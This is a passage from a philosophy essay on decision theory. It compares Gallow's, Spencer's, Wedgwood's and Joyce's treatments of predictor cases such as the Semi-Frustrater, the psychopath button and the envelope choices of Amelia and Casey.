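Gallow's rule can favour an act that is worse than another in every state. One example is Spencer and Wells's Semi-Frustrater, which resembles paying for a coin in Damascus. An agent points to a white box or a black box and gets what is inside. A predictor has put $100 in the box he expected her not to point to. He has scanned the half of her brain that controls her left hand, so he is always right if she points with that hand. If she points with her right hand, he is right only half the time, but she has to pay $1.

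Using the right hand costs $1 and doesn't change what is in either box, so pointing to a given box with the left hand is always better by $1. Yet people who use their left hand get nothing, while people who use their right hand get $49 on average. The main comparisons under Gallow's rule are

- black with the right hand over white with the left: 98
- white with the right hand over black with the left: 98
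- either box with the left hand over the same box with the right: 2.

The comparisons form a cycle, so the agent can't act on all of them. She gives priority to those with a strength of 98 and so uses her right hand.

Gallow thinks this is the correct verdict. He accepts that the agent always has a reason to prefer an act to any act it dominates, but he thinks stronger reasons can override this one. He compares the case to God offering you as many days in heaven as you ask for. Any number you name is worse than a larger one, but it must be permissible to name some number. In his words, "Everyone's sin is no one's sin." In the Semi-Frustrater, too, the agent has a reason to prefer something else to each of her options.

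The comparison with heaven isn't exact, because in that case every option is dominated. In the Semi-Frustrater, nothing dominates pointing with the left hand, so the agent could obey the dominance principle and still choose a box. Gallow therefore also needs to claim that foreseeing $100 of regret is as serious an objection to a left-handed choice as being dominated would be. Someone who accepts Joyce's view of regret will deny this.

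Spencer also thinks the agent should use the hand that is harder to predict. But if she can no longer choose the black box, the case is an ordinary Newcomb problem, and pointing to the white box with her left hand is better by $1 than her only alternative. So she should use her left hand when there is one box and her right hand when there are two. Spencer argues that no theory can give both verdicts if it scores each act independently of the other options, as causal and evidential decision theory do.

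This helps Wedgwood a little. If Spencer is right about both cases, a good theory must let the available options affect how acts compare, so benchmark theory isn't flawed just for doing so. But the second box in the Semi-Frustrater gives the agent a new reason to regret using her left hand, whereas eight copies of a button give Johnny no new reason for or against anything, so the reply doesn't explain why the copies should lead him to push.

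### Whether it matters what the agent expects to do

Wedgwood, Barnett, Gallow and Podgorski use the agent's credences in states given each act, but not her credences in the acts themselves. Joyce and Arntzenius use both. One can see exactly what difference this makes when there are two acts. If x is the agent's credence that she will do A, then

CU(A) − CU(B) = x × margin(A, B) − (1 − x) × margin(B, A).

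At Johnny's equilibrium the two regrets cancel out, as they do for Joyce's assassin, because 10/99 × 89 equals 89/99 × 10. Joyce thinks the weights 10/99 and 89/99 are essential, since they reflect how likely Johnny thinks it is that he is a psychopath.

The rival rules compare 89 with 10 without the weights, which is equivalent to setting x at 1/2 in the formula. If Johnny thought he was equally likely to push or refrain, his credence that he was a psychopath would be 0.45, and pushing would score −39.5, half of −79. So when there are two acts, these rules recommend the same act that causal decision theory recommends to someone who thinks she is equally likely to do either. That makes the recommendation stable, but it needs a justification when the agent has good evidence that she is more likely to do one than the other.

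Gallow argues that the agent's act credences may not be good evidence about the state of the world. She may not know what they are, or they may have no connection with how she will choose. Someone who follows evidential decision theory will go to Damascus for the cake even if she initially expected to go to Aleppo. Her initial expectation is then no evidence about where the cake is, but her choice can still be irrational according to causal decision theory because of it. Gallow adds that she is free to form the intention to go to Damascus. Once she has formed it, she will expect to go there, and the theory will endorse going. He finds it strange that she may take each step when she reaches it but may not now choose to take both.

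A causal decision theorist can answer that forming the intention doesn't move the cake. As with the helpful predictor's prize, this answer is more persuasive if the agent had good grounds for her initial credence.

Spencer makes the opposite complaint, that the rules ignore too much. Gallow illustrates it in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* with Amelia, who must choose between two envelopes. If her fairy godfather predicted that she would take envelope a, he put $1 in a, and if he predicted that she would take b, he put $2 in b. The other envelope is empty, and she is certain that he predicted correctly. The margins are 1 for a and 2 for b, so under the rules she should take b. But if she knows that she will take a, she can work out that a contains $1 and b contains nothing. Spencer thinks it must be permissible to choose an option that you know you will choose and know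 to be the best.

Gallow accepts that the rules conflict with this principle but argues that causal decision theory does too. Suppose Casey faces a similar choice, with $1 in envelope c or $1,000 in envelope d, and is 99.9% confident that he will take c. Envelope c scores 0.999 and d scores 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so causal decision theory requires him to take d. If 99.9% confidence is enough for knowledge, Casey knows that d is empty. Gallow compares this to buying insurance, which can be rational even if you know you won't need it, because you can know something and still have a small chance of being wrong.

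I think the insurance comparison supports causal decision theory more than it supports its rivals. Casey takes d because of a small chance of a large prize. If Amelia is 99.9% confident that she will take a, then by her own estimate a is worth $0.999 and b is worth $0.002. Taking b offers no small chance of a large prize to make up for the difference, but the pairwise rules still require her to take b. If she is certain that she will take a, her credences conditional on taking b may be undefined, and Gallow concedes that the rules may then yield no recommendation.

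Spencer's own theory takes a middle course. He thinks an agent can be guided by a measure of value only if the act that maximises it would still maximise it once she had decided on that act. If causal expected utility can guide her in this way, she should maximise it using her current credences. In Spencer's shell game, an agent should therefore take the $5 shell if and only if she is confident that she will take it.

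Causal expected utility can't guide Johnny, because once he decided to push or to refrain, that option would no longer have the highest causal expected utility. As Gallow describes Spencer's theory, an agent with two such options should usually choose the one with the higher evidential expected utility, so Johnny refrains. Spencer therefore agrees with Wedgwood and Gallow about the button, but not because of how much Johnny would regret each act. Spencer's theory also lets Amelia take the envelope she expects to take. However, its advice to her still depends on what she initially expects to do, and if she begins 80% confident that she will take a, she has to settle for $1.
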